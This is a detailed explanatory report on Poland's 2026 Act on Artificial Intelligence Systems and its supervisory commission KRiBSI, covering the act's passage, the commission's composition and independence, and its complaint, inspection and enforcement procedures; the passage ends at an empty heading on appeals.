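# Poland's Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems and its supervisory commission, KRiBSI

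## Why did Poland need its own AI law, and how was it passed?

The Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems (*ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*) is a Polish statute of 3 July 2026. It sets up the national system for applying the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The main part of that system is a new supervisory body, the Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji (Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence), or KRiBSI. KRiBSI is Poland's market surveillance authority for AI, so it checks AI systems on the market and can order a company to correct or withdraw them. It also gives companies opinions on how the law applies to them and runs a supervised programme for testing new systems.

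The Ministry of Digital Affairs published the first draft of the bill in October 2024. The Sejm and the Senate, the lower and upper houses of parliament, finished work on it in July 2026, eleven months after the EU's deadline for naming supervisors.

### What the AI Act leaves to member states

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) regulates AI according to the harm it can do. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. High-risk systems are those used for purposes that the regulation lists as dangerous to health, safety or rights, such as hiring and credit scoring. These systems stay legal, but their developers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Transparency duties cover a wider group of systems. People should know when they are talking to a machine, and AI-generated content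 should be marked. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which the European Commission mainly supervises.

An EU regulation binds companies directly, so Poland did not need to copy these duties into its own law, and the Polish act has no chapter on them. Poland still had to set up enforcement. Each member state must name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that assess AI systems before sale. It must also decide how complaints, inspections, fines and appeals work under its own law. The government argued in the bill's statement of reasons, the Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*, that only a statute could do this in Poland, because it involved new powers over companies, a complaints procedure and penalties.

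The government's case for a new institution rested mostly on staffing. The minister for digital affairs could not be the supervisor, since the AI Act requires independence from the government administration. The competition, telecoms and data protection regulators had all recently taken on other heavy EU duties. According to the ministry's analysis, none of them had the mix of specialists that the regulation demands, from AI and cybersecurity to fundamental rights. Dividing the work would have made these regulators compete for the same small pool of experts. The government also pointed to Spain, which had already chosen a new specialised body, and to a consultation in April 2024 in which most respondents favoured one. The AI Act does not rule out giving the task to an existing regulator, so creating a new body was a policy choice.

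### Which duties apply in December 2026

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The EU has since changed the timetable through the "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify its digital rules.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Applies |
| National authorities and penalties | 2 August 2025 | Applies |
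| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Applies; European Commission fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Applies |
| High-risk systems in listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Postponed |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Not yet |

The transparency duties, including the marking of AI-generated content, started on the original date, as Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026) noted when the president signed the Polish act. The Omnibus mainly concerns the high-risk duties. Under the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, these would start no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The dates for high-risk systems in the Polish government's statement of reasons predate these changes, so they are unreliable for planning.

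The moving timetable also shaped the Polish act. The Sejm's *Uzasadnienie* states that the bill does not complete the country's system of AI supervision. The ministry plans further legislation to add authorities for medicine, transport, policing and border control once the rules for high-risk systems have settled. KRiBSI therefore starts with the bans and the transparency duties, while supervision of high-risk systems, the largest regulated category, comes later.

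### Whom the act covers and whom it leaves out

The Polish act follows the scope of the AI Act. It covers companies that develop, import or sell AI systems and organisations, including public bodies, that use them in their work. Article 3(2) of the final text, Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), extends the provisions on AI systems to general-purpose models unless the act provides otherwise.

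That clause was one of the few points of scope contested in the Sejm's second reading. Konfederacja, a right-wing opposition party, proposed deleting it or, failing that, limiting it to what the AI Act itself provides. The Sejm's digital affairs committee opposed both versions. Its report gives no reasons for the proposals, but Konfederacja was probably worried that a broad national clause might lead to a second supervisor for models the European Commission already supervises. That risk seems modest, since a Polish statute cannot override an EU regulation on who supervises them.

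Articles 2 and 3 exclude the following:

- national defence;
- national security, including the work of the secret services and of the two military services, for counter-intelligence and intelligence;
- scientific research and development, except tests in real-world conditions;
- systems that entered use solely for research before the AI Act came into force;
- free and open-source systems, unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency duties;
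- people who use AI purely for personal purposes.

The last exclusion applies when someone plans a holiday with a chatbot, but not when they use it for a business, a farm or even a small sideline that Polish law lets people run without registering.

The government argued that scientists should be free to develop new technology without extra requirements, and that the AI Act takes the same approach. Drawing the line at real-world testing seems sensible, because that is when a system begins to affect people outside the laboratory.

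Article 2(2) makes the prime minister or, where there is one, the minister who coordinates the secret services responsible for checking how the services use AI. The government wanted to keep their activities entirely outside KRiBSI's supervision. It argued that defence and security need special procedures which may not fit general rules on AI, and that an outside inspection could expose methods, information and the identities of officers. The bill added no procedure for the checks because existing law on control within the government administration would govern them.

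EU law supports much of this, since the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. But the Polish exclusion depends on who is acting, while the EU one depends on the system's purpose. If a security agency used the same tool in an ordinary criminal investigation, the AI Act could apply to that use, and the only Polish authority able to check it would be the politician already responsible for the agency. Article 2(2) also sets no standard for the check, although the government describes it in its reasons for the law as a check on compliance with the AI Act. Article 119 provides a modest counterweight by requiring the Internal Security Agency and the Foreign Intelligence Agency to cover their use of AI in a separate part of their activity reports.

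None of this caused a dispute in parliament. No amendment at the second reading concerned Article 2, and the Senate only removed one redundant word from it.

### From first draft to final vote

The ministry held its first consultation, on the general assumptions of the law, from 2 to 23 April 2024, before the EU institutions had signed the AI Act. The public could then comment on a full draft from 16 October to 15 November 2024, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Parliament adopted Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

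Two revisions came out in 2025. The first, *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2025), is dated 10 February and marked as returned for renewed agreement within the government. The second, also titled *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2025), is dated 2 September, a month after the EU deadline. Both open with nearly the same definition of supervision as the final act, so the basic design was stable by early 2025.

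The impact assessment for the September draft, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2025), names the two officials behind the project. Dariusz Standerski, a deputy minister, had political responsibility for it. Pamela Krzypkowska, then head of the ministry's research and innovation department, was the contact for questions about its substance. A year later, parliament approved her as KRiBSI's first chair.

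The Council of Ministers adopted the bill on 31 March 2026. TVP Info, the public broadcaster's news service, presented it as a law about citizens' complaints, inspections and severe penalties for companies. The bill reached the Sejm on 9 April as print no. 2443. On 23 April, the president of the data protection office submitted an opinion, and the employers' confederation Lewiatan sent the Speaker a position paper proposing amendments, *Propozycje poprawek Konfederacji Lewiatan do Projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026).

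The Sejm held the bill's first reading on 29 April, as IT w Administracji, a trade magazine for public-sector IT, reported, and sent it to the Committee on Digitalisation, Innovation and New Technologies. A standing subcommittee on AI reviewed the text on 13 and 14 May and produced a consolidated version, the Sejm's *Sprawozdanie podkomisji* (2026). The full committee completed its work on 28 May. Its report, the Sejm's *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii o rządowym projekcie ustawy* (2026), recommended passing the bill and attached two minority motions on the choice of KRiBSI's leadership from members of Law and Justice (PiS), the largest opposition party.

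The parties' differences were clearest at the second reading on 10 June, when members tabled 19 amendments. The committee reviewed them the same day in the Sejm's *Dodatkowe sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii o rządowym projekcie ustawy* (2026). It supported all six from the Left, the party of the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski. It opposed all thirteen from Konfederacja, although the committee's chairman, Bartłomiej Pejo, belongs to that party. Apart from the two on general-purpose models, most of Konfederacja's amendments would have kept KRiBSI but limited its powers by narrowing inspections, softening the follow-up to warnings and fines, or giving more weight to its advisory council.

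Gawkowski defended the bill chiefly as industrial policy. The minister told the Sejm that Poland should be an architect of AI systems and no longer a tenant paying rent for foreign ones. On 11 June the Sejm passed the bill by 421 votes to 3, with 18 abstentions, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Obywatele będą mogli skarżyć łamanie przepisów o AI. Sejm przyjął ustawę* (2026). The governing coalition is much smaller than that, so most of the opposition must have voted in favour. Such agreement is unusual in the Sejm, which often divides between government and opposition. That morning, it had split 229 to 180 over whether to speed up a bill on drug addiction, according to the stenographic record of the Sejm (2026).

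The Senate took up the bill on 25 June and made 25 amendments, most of them corrections. One fixed a reference to a 2005 statute that the Sejm had dated 2025. Another removed an article on asset declarations that contradicted a later one. This lowered the numbers of most later articles by one, so article numbers in documents from June do not match those in the published act.

The last amendment was more substantive and concerned the deadline for appointing the first chair. The bill gave the Sejm two months from entry into force to make the appointment with the Senate's consent. The Senat (2026) objected that the Sejm could use nearly all of that time and leave senators none for reflection, so it proposed a month for each house. The Sejm's committee report of 2 July, *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii o uchwale Senatu* (2026), recommended accepting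 the other 24 amendments and rejecting this one. The Sejm took its final votes the next day, and Article 125 of the published act keeps the original deadlines. Both houses approved Krzypkowska in September, within the two months, so the problem the Senate feared did not arise this time.

### Signature and entry into force

President Karol Nawrocki's office announced on Friday 24 July that he had signed the act, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Prezydent podpisał ustawę regulującą rynek sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce* (2026). His signature was not a formality, since on the same day he sent another government law, a windfall tax on fuel companies, to the Constitutional Tribunal, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nowy zakaz dla właścicieli psów i kotów. Prezydent podpisał tzw. ustawę łańcuchową* (2026).

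The Journal of Laws published the act on 27 July as item 1003. Under Article 127 it took effect in three steps:

- **28 July 2026:** the minister's duty to prepare the office that serves KRiBSI (Article 125(4)).
- **11 August 2026:** most of the act, including the provisions that create KRiBSI and those on the regulatory sandbox, the supervised test programme.
- **28 October 2026:** individual opinions and official explanations (Articles 8–18), inspections and proceedings (chapters 3–5), penalties (chapter 8) and changes to other statutes (chapter 9).

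For eleven weeks, KRiBSI existed in law but could not inspect or fine anyone. Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026) reported in August that people could complain from October. The newspaper had earlier expected that KRiBSI could start work in November.

### Why Poland was late

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Poland's provisions creating KRiBSI took effect on 11 August 2026, and its powers to punish followed on 28 October 2026, almost fifteen months after the deadline. The AI Act's bans applied to companies in Poland throughout the delay, but no Polish authority could fine anyone for breaking them until KRiBSI gained those powers.

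The bill spent much longer inside the government than in parliament. The government stage took seventeen and a half months, from the start of the autumn 2024 consultation to adoption by the Council of Ministers, and nearly seven of those months came after the September 2025 draft. Parliament then took twelve weeks, from the bill's arrival in the Sejm to the final vote.

The government's documents explain the delay only in part. Officials were waiting for European Commission guidelines on high-risk systems, and then the Omnibus reopened the rules those guidelines were meant to clarify. That is a good reason for leaving the high-risk authorities to a later law, but it does not explain the delay in creating KRiBSI, because the duty to name a supervisor was fixed and did not depend on the guidelines. Creating a new institution probably took extra time as well, since it needed a budget, appointment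 rules and a place in the administration, which an existing regulator would already have had. Parts of the paperwork also became outdated. The statement of reasons sent to the Sejm in April 2026 still listed some of the EU's preparatory work as due "by the end of 2025".

Like Poland, Lithuania missed the date. Its parliament was still working on an implementing law on 15 October 2026, when members approved the bill after the debate stage, according to a parliamentary press release carried by the news agency ELTA (*Numatoma sukurti dirbtinio intelekto sistemos teisinį reguliavimą*, 2026).

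## Who sits on KRiBSI, and how independent is it?

KRiBSI is a seven-member board that decides by vote. The chair and two deputies are paid. Four existing regulators each name one of the other members, who are unpaid. Article 19 of the act, as it appears in Dziennik Ustaw, lists the seats, and Articles 28 and 31 set the terms of the chair and deputies.

| Seat | Who fills it | Term |
|---|---|---|
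| Chair | Sejm, with the Senate's consent | 5 years, at most two terms |
| Two deputies | Chair, after open recruitment | 5 years |
| Member | President of the competition and consumer protection office (UOKiK) | Not fixed |
| Member | Financial Supervision Authority (KNF) | Not fixed |
| Member | National Broadcasting Council (KRRiT) | Not fixed |
| Member | President of the telecoms regulator (UKE) | Not fixed |

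The chair and deputies must each be a Polish citizen with a master's degree, no conviction for an intentional crime, a significant record in AI and at least three years in management at organisations active in digitalisation. During the 2024 consultation, the Polish Chamber of Commerce, KIG (2024), asked for wider criteria because AI has many uses, but the final wording still favours people from IT. An employment lawyer who had worked on AI for years but had never managed anyone in that field would probably not qualify.

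A five-person panel runs the recruitment of deputies and gives the chair a shortlist of up to three names. The chair picks two of the panel's members, including its head. The Social Council (KRiBSI's advisory body), the president of the data protection office and the president of the Polish Academy of Sciences each pick one. The chair therefore strongly influences both the shortlist and the final choice.

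### How the votes add up

Article 21 sets a quorum of five. The commission decides by simple majority in an open vote, and the chair, or a deputy the chair has named, breaks ties. The table shows what would happen if the chair and deputies voted one way and the regulators' members the other.

| People present | Chair and deputies | Regulators' members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 3 | 2 | Chair's side wins |
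| Six | 3 | 3 | Chair's side wins on the casting vote |
| Seven | 3 | 4 | Regulators' members win |
| Five, with no deputies in office | 1 | 4 | Regulators' members win |

When all seven members attend, the chair's side needs one other member to vote with it or abstain. An abstention is enough because a simple majority counts only votes for and against, and the chair's side wins a 3–3 tie. The regulators' members can deny the meeting a quorum if three of them stay away, because only four people would remain.

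Such clean splits will probably be rare, because a consumer regulator and a broadcasting regulator have little reason to vote together on most cases. But the deputies' votes are not fully independent of the chair. The chair appoints them, and the act, which protects the chair with a list of grounds for dismissal, has no such list for deputies. Article 34 treats their appointment as an employment relationship under the Labour Code, whose general rule lets the appointing body recall such an employee at any time. If that rule applies here, a deputy who often votes against the chair risks being recalled.

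The four members sent by regulators are in a similar position towards those regulators. Article 19 declares all seven people independent in their KRiBSI work but gives these four no fixed term or protection from recall.

### Conflicts of interest and dismissal

The chair and deputies may not take other jobs, except in teaching and research, and may not belong to a political party or a trade union. On taking office they declare that they have no conflict of interest. Article 36 bars the chair, the deputies, the four members and the ministry employees who work for KRiBSI from owning shares in, sitting on the boards of or working for entities that KRiBSI and the digital affairs minister supervise. The AI Act covers any organisation that uses AI in its work, so on a broad reading this would rule out shares in almost any large company.

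The Sejm can dismiss the chair early only with the Senate's consent and only on six grounds:

- a final conviction for an intentional crime, including a tax crime;
- a court ban on holding senior public posts;
- a breach of the conflict-of-interest rules in Articles 35 and 36;
- resignation;
- loss of Polish citizenship;
- inability to do the job because of an illness lasting more than three months.

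The act does not list poor performance or disagreement with the government as grounds for dismissing the chair. This is the strongest protection in the act, since a new parliamentary majority could not replace the chair just because it wanted someone else. The Senate's consent is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because if the Senate passes no resolution within a month, the law counts that as consent.

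### The Social Council

The chair can be dismissed for breaching the conflict-of-interest rules only on a motion from the Social Council for Artificial Intelligence. The Council has 9 to 15 unpaid members who serve two-year terms. Those who can nominate candidates include the Ombudsman and the ombudsmen for children, patients and small businesses, the chief labour inspector, local government, trade unions, employers, chambers of commerce, universities and non-governmental organisations. KRiBSI then chooses the members from the nominees.

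The Council can give opinions on its own initiative, which KRiBSI must publish but does not have to follow. The Council can also pass on requests to open proceedings against a company. Its most important role is in the dismissal of the chair, where it keeps Sejm deputies from inventing a conflict of interest to remove a chair they find inconvenient.

The weakness is how much control KRiBSI has over the Council. It selects the members, appoints the Council's chair from two candidates and adopts its rules of procedure. It can also remove a member for a breach of secrecy or a conflict of interest. A KRiBSI chair with a loyal majority on the commission could therefore help choose the only people able to start this kind of dismissal. The wide range of nominating bodies makes a fully compliant Council unlikely, but a motion needs a majority of the full Council, so a few cautious members could block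 it. Letting the nominating bodies fill some seats directly would have avoided the problem.

### Independence from the ministry

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". It also requires them to have adequate money, equipment and permanently available expert staff. It does not require a separate office or budget, so member states have considerable discretion in how they set up these authorities.

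Much of the Polish act meets this standard. Parliament, not the government, chooses the chair, and the chair reports to the Sejm by 31 March each year. By law, the chair earns eight times the civil service base amount and the deputies earn seven times, so the minister cannot reward or punish them through their salaries.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs, however, provides KRiBSI's office and administration under Article 43. The inspectors are ministry employees, and the chair's and deputies' pay comes from the part of the state budget that the minister controls. The ministry's director general, its top civil servant, handles personnel matters for KRiBSI's support unit "in cooperation" with the chair, but the act does not specify whose view prevails if they disagree.

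To separate the staff from their employer, the ministry, the act makes them independent when they carry out tasks for KRiBSI and allows only the board to issue decisions on breaches of the law. These rules protect the final vote better than the work that comes before it, because inspectors collect the evidence on which the board relies and their careers depend on the ministry. The arrangement would be hardest to defend in a case about the ministry's own AI systems, where inspectors would be checking their employer.

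KRiBSI's independence also depends on its resources. Article 27 requires the chair to set out each year what staff and equipment KRiBSI needs to meet the EU standard. If something is missing, the minister must take steps to provide it. The chair can therefore formally raise a shortage, but relies on the minister to fix it.

The minister's power to name an acting chair is less worrying. It applies only when a chair dies or is dismissed, because a chair whose term has run out stays until a successor takes over. The minister's choice is also limited to the two deputies, whom the previous chair appointed.

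The arrangement probably satisfies the wording of Article 70, but putting the supervisor's staff in the minister's office fits poorly with the government's own argument that the minister was not independent enough to be the supervisor. Sharing an office saves money and gets a new body working sooner, which is a fair argument for a country already a year late. That argument would be stronger if the act set a date for KRiBSI to move to its own staff.

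KRiBSI also has to keep some distance from industry. Article 6 makes it responsible for supporting innovation and competitiveness as well as for enforcing the law. Some business groups wanted it to put innovation and competitiveness first. KIG, for example, argued that KRiBSI should at first bring companies, researchers and officials together rather than concentrate on supervision. Talking to companies can help KRiBSI enforce the law by teaching it how their systems work, but its two roles can conflict when a promising Polish company breaks the rules.

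### What critics said and what changed

The composition of KRiBSI changed several times between the first draft and the published act. The 2024 draft gave the Ombudsman a representative on the board, a seat that no longer exists, and had the prime minister appoint the deputies from candidates the chair proposed. According to TVP Info, the government's 2026 bill had the heads of the competition and telecoms offices sit on the board in person. In the final act, each of the four regulators names a member.

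Two civil society organisations, Centrum Cyfrowe and Fundacja Instrat, objected early on to how the deputies would be chosen. Their *Stanowisko ws. projektu Ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2024) warned of influence from interest groups and of deputies too close to the chair. It proposed that the Social Council should recommend candidates, or at least give an opinion on them. The final act partly addresses these objections. It removes the prime minister from the process and gives the Council one of the five places on the recruitment panel, but the chair still appoints the deputies.

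PiS wanted broader political agreement on the chair. One of its two minority motions in the Sejm committee's report would have required a three-fifths majority to appoint the chair, and the other proposed a different recruitment panel. The higher threshold would have forced the coalition to seek opposition votes, which is useful for a post meant to stand above party politics. It might also have left the post empty for months when KRiBSI was already late.

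The industry's main complaint was about the members from other institutions. The IT and telecoms chamber PIIT (2025) doubted that people who came in for meetings could be independent of their home institutions or keep up with the technology. It expected them to become, at best, advisers to the chair and deputies, and thought it would become unclear who was responsible for what. It suggested a professional board of KRiBSI's own employees, for which other institutions could still propose candidates. In July 2025 PIIT (2025) warned that without a strong professional body Poland could end up with only a marginal role in European AI.

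The ministry kept the visiting members. PIIT was probably right about the workload, because four unpaid people with other jobs cannot study every file closely. But a board of only KRiBSI employees would have had no outside members to outvote the chair and no direct link to the regulators that supervise banks, broadcasters and telecoms companies.

On 2 June 2026 the ministry asked the Ombudsman's office for its view on a new wording of Article 32, under which the Ombudsman would name one member of the recruitment panel. Stanisław Trociuk (2026), the deputy Ombudsman, replied the next day that this was hard to reconcile with the office's constitutional position, because the Ombudsman might later have to examine a complaint about a recruitment in which his own representative had taken part. The published act gives the Ombudsman no place on the panel, so the objection seems to have worked.

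### Why the data protection office has no seat

The president of the data protection office (UODO) has no vote on KRiBSI, although many AI systems process personal data. The office names one member of the deputies' recruitment panel, and Article 20 requires KRiBSI to cooperate with the office on test programmes that involve personal data. The chair can also list the office among the bodies that protect fundamental rights under Article 77 of the AI Act. Bodies on that list may attend KRiBSI's meetings without a vote and ask it to open an inspection.

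A likely reason for leaving the office out is its independence, which EU data protection law guarantees in stricter terms than the AI Act uses for AI supervisors. With a seat, its representative could have been outvoted on a case the office was also investigating, a conflict much like the one Trociuk described. But leaving the office out means that a company may face two separate proceedings over one system, and that the people voting on it may include no data protection specialist. A reasonable compromise might have been to give the office a seat but no vote in cases it was already handling.

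Independence matters more for high-risk systems used by the police, border guards and courts. Under Article 74(8) of the AI Act, a member state must have these systems supervised by its data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions in Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for the police and criminal justice. Those conditions include a separate public budget and staff who answer only to the authority. KRiBSI would struggle to meet them because it relies on ministry staff.

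Article 5 of the Polish act makes KRiBSI the market surveillance authority for AI systems, with no exception for policing or border control. But the bill's statement of reasons, in the Sejm file, leaves those uses to a later law, so the choice of supervisor still appears open. The postponement of the high-risk duties gives Poland time to decide, and the data protection office is the obvious candidate because it would qualify without being redesigned.

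### The first chair

The Sejm had to write nomination rules before it could choose anyone. On 4 September 2026 it allowed either its speaker or a group of 35 deputies to nominate candidates, as Łozińska reported in *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?* (2026). Civil society groups worried that the Sejm would choose behind closed doors. In *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026), published on 10 September, the transparency group Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog and 21 other organisations called for a list of candidates and a public hearing.

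A day later, Łozińska (2026), in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?*, reported that a hearing would take place the following Tuesday and that the only candidate so far was Pamela Krzypkowska, deputy director of the ministry's GovTech department. She was previously head of research and innovation, responsible for PLLuM, the national language model, and for two AI computing centres, in Poznań and Kraków. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026), she had also worked at Microsoft and has degrees in mathematics and information science and in philosophy.

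The Senate held the hearing on 15 September. Krzypkowska spoke for almost an hour and a half and presented KRiBSI mainly as a regulator that gives companies legal certainty rather than punishing them. Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026) reported that civil society representatives asked about the regulator's independence, among other things. The hearing met one of the groups' two demands, but because there was only one candidate, it could test her suitability without showing whether someone else would have been better.

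On 18 September the Sejm appointed her by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions. The law itself had passed almost without opposition, so many deputies evidently wanted the institution but did not want to endorse its first head. She would have met the three-fifths threshold PiS wanted if it were based on votes cast (261), but not if it were based on all 460 deputies (276).

The Senate gave its consent on 24 September. Krzypkowska stressed that she would be independent of the ministry where she had worked, according to Bankier.pl's *Polska ma "szeryfa" od AI. Senat zatwierdził szefową nowego urzędu* (2026). The law supports her independence, since the minister cannot dismiss her. Her experience is also an advantage for a body that has to start from nothing. But she was the ministry's contact for the substance of the bill, and she may now have to judge public services built on a model she once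 oversaw. Article 24 deals with excluding a chair who is a party to a case, and it is unclear whether it would cover her earlier responsibilities. She could settle much of the doubt by publishing a list of the ministry projects on which she will not vote.

### Can KRiBSI take decisions yet?

KRiBSI can take decisions, but with very little margin. By 2 November 2026, it had announced its first meeting, the start of recruitment for the Social Council and the launch of online services on its homepage, but had not named the four members or any deputies there.

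Without deputies, KRiBSI has five members, the chair and one from each of the four regulators. The quorum is also five, so all four regulators must have named someone if the first meeting passed valid resolutions. One absence, or one exclusion over a conflict of interest, is enough to stop a vote. For now the regulators' members have four of the five votes, which is the reverse of the balance of power critics feared. If the chair's post became vacant, the minister would have no deputy to name as acting chair.

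KRiBSI is unlikely to have both deputies in office before 2027. The panel that recruits them needs a member from the Social Council, so KRiBSI has to fill the Council first. Centrum Cyfrowe and Fundacja Instrat pointed out in 2024 that giving the Council a role in these appointments would require setting it up beforehand. Once the Council is filled, candidates for deputy must have at least 21 days to apply.

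People had begun sending complaints to KRiBSI by the end of September, as Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026) reported, about a month before it gained the power to inspect anyone. In early December Krzypkowska said that most Polish companies did not understand the AI rules and that this was in a sense not their fault, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Szefowa Komisji Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa AI* (2026). She said explaining the rules was one of KRiBSI's tasks.

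## How does KRiBSI investigate and punish breaches?

Suppose a call-centre worker believes that her employer uses software to judge employees' emotions from their voices. The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, so the employer could face the highest category of fine. The worker can complain to KRiBSI, which can inspect the employer, open formal proceedings and impose a penalty. The employer can then appeal to the competition court in Warsaw. Articles 48 to 85 of the Polish act, as published in Dziennik Ustaw, govern most of this procedure, and Articles 104 to 114 cover penalties.

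### Making a complaint

Under Article 59, any person, company or other organisation can complain, even if the system has not affected them. The complaint must name or describe the system, set out the facts and explain why the complainant thinks someone has broken the AI Act or the Polish act. The complaint need not identify who runs the system if the complainant cannot find out. Complainants file electronically, or on paper if that is impossible.

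Nasz Dziennik's *Od środy można składać skargi na działanie systemów AI* (2026) gave a wrong decision by an AI system as an example of what people could complain about, but such a decision is not always a breach. If a bank's software unfairly refuses someone a loan, the bank may not have broken any AI Act duty that applies yet, because the EU has postponed the rules for credit scoring. Some early complaints will probably fail for this reason.

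If a complaint shows that a breach may have occurred, KRiBSI opens proceedings. On the day its powers began, Krzypkowska said that KRiBSI had to examine every complaint, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś rusza nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* (2026). The act sets no specific deadline for examining complaints and does not expressly require KRiBSI to tell complainants what it decided. A spending cap may limit how quickly KRiBSI can work. Article 126 limits the act's cost to the state budget to 23.74 million zł in 2027, and the chair has to cut costs if spending threatens to exceed that amount.

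Once proceedings open, only the accused is a party to them. As a complainant, the worker has no right to read the file, comment on her employer's evidence or appeal if KRiBSI drops the case. Polish competition law works the same way, but a person who complains to the data protection office about the use of their own data becomes a party.

The competition model helps a small regulator by keeping trade secrets among fewer people and making short deadlines easier to meet, and the AI Act does not require more. But the worker may know better than anyone how the software treats staff, and KRiBSI can close her case without hearing her again. Requiring KRiBSI to give complainants brief reasons would have been a small burden. Article 58 lets the Social Council and the public bodies that protect fundamental rights request proceedings, so a disappointed complainant can try to persuade one of them to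 do so.

### Inspections

KRiBSI can inspect under its approved plan, in response to information it receives or as part of general monitoring. It must normally give seven days' notice and inspect remotely. Under Article 49(4), it can inspect on site, without notice or both if it has a justified suspicion that a system has harmed someone's life, health, safety or fundamental rights, or if such harm is significantly likely.

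This exception is fairly wide because it covers fundamental rights. In the call-centre case, KRiBSI could argue that covert monitoring of emotions already harms employees' rights. It would have good reason to skip the notice, because a week is enough time to switch off a feature or change its settings. Going on site matters less, since most of the evidence about software is in documents, logs and cloud accounts.

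Article 52 allows inspectors to demand documents, emails, storage devices and access to IT systems, including another company's cloud service if the inspected company can use it. They can also copy and secure material, ask for explanations, and record the inspection if they tell the company first. The material must relate to the subject of the inspection, and the inspectors must keep it confidential. Companies also keep their protections under Poland's general law on business inspections, such as the right to object to an inspection.

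Konfederacja tried to narrow this access in June. One of its amendments, listed in the Sejm committee's supplementary report, would have limited inspectors to data "absolutely necessary" for assessing the risk an AI system poses. It would also have explicitly protected personal data and trade secrets. The committee recommended rejecting the amendment, and the final act does not include it.

Companies have reason to worry about inspectors reading their email, because "related to the subject of the inspection" is a loose limit and the inspectors are the first to interpret it. But Konfederacja's test would have been a poor fit for many cases, because KRiBSI needs to know what happened more than how risky the system is when it decides whether an employer has used a banned system or a company has failed to label a deepfake.

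Article 54 protects communications with lawyers. If the company declares that a document is protected, the inspector must leave it where it is and may check only its author, addressee, title, subject and date. If the inspector doubts the declaration, the document goes under seal to the competition court, which has a month to decide. The company must prove that the protection applies. Konfederacja wanted to delete this requirement, but it seems reasonable because the company knows the document's purpose and the inspector cannot read it to find out.

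Article 54 may protect lawyers' letters and emails less than companies expect, because it refers to their legal protection "in the course of" the inspection. A lawyer's memo written a year earlier, warning that the call-centre software might be illegal, may fall outside it. If courts read the article that way, companies could become reluctant to ask for frank written advice, which would make it harder for them to follow the law.

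### From inspection to decision

The inspector writes a record of the inspection, and the company has 14 days to sign it or object. If the record shows irregularities, KRiBSI issues recommendations and normally allows at least 30 days to carry them out. It can set a shorter deadline if the company agrees or has committed the same breach before.

It is unclear whether a company that follows the recommendations can still be fined. Article 57 allows KRiBSI to open proceedings if the company does not fix the problem or does not report that it has done so. Article 58, however, requires KRiBSI to open proceedings whenever an inspection shows that a breach may have occurred, and makes no exception for companies that have since complied. KRiBSI could settle this by explaining publicly how it will apply the two articles.

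Proceedings may last no more than six months from the day the company receives the order opening them. During that time, KRiBSI can issue a warning if it has a justified suspicion of a breach. The warning lists what the company should do, such as blocking access to the system, correcting it or informing the people it affects. The company then has 21 days to report what it has done.

If the company does not act, KRiBSI can order it to inform those people, notify other authorities and publish that the company ignored the warning. Konfederacja proposed removing the power to order the company to inform people and instead letting KRiBSI consider the company's inaction in its final decision. That would have been easier on companies, but the call centre employees might have waited months to learn that software was assessing their emotions.

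If KRiBSI finds a breach and has not reached a settlement with the company, it issues a decision ordering the company to remedy the effects within 14 days. When it decides on a fine, it must consider whether the company met that deadline.

### The urgent route

Article 63 provides a faster procedure for cases where a system could injure someone if KRiBSI took six months to act. KRiBSI must start this procedure when it has sufficient reason to think that a system poses a serious risk, and it has at most seven days from opening the case. If it finds a direct risk to life, health, safety or fundamental rights, it can order the operator to stop using the system or withdraw it, with immediate effect if necessary.

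In the AI Act, "operator" covers developers, importers and distributors as well as organisations that use a system. Anyone who ignores the order commits a petty offence, and a court can impose a fine or restriction of liberty, which in Poland usually means unpaid community work. The same penalties apply to people who obstruct inspections or proceedings.

The seven-day limit protects companies from a long emergency case, but it may be difficult to meet. KRiBSI can ask research institutes and other bodies under the digital affairs minister for technical help with an inspection, but it must ask at least three days before the inspection starts, even in urgent cases. Until KRiBSI has deputies, a single absence could also block the vote. KRiBSI will probably have to gather most of its evidence before it formally opens an urgent case. The act does not specify what happens if the seven days run out,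 although KRiBSI could presumably continue under the ordinary procedure.

### Appeals

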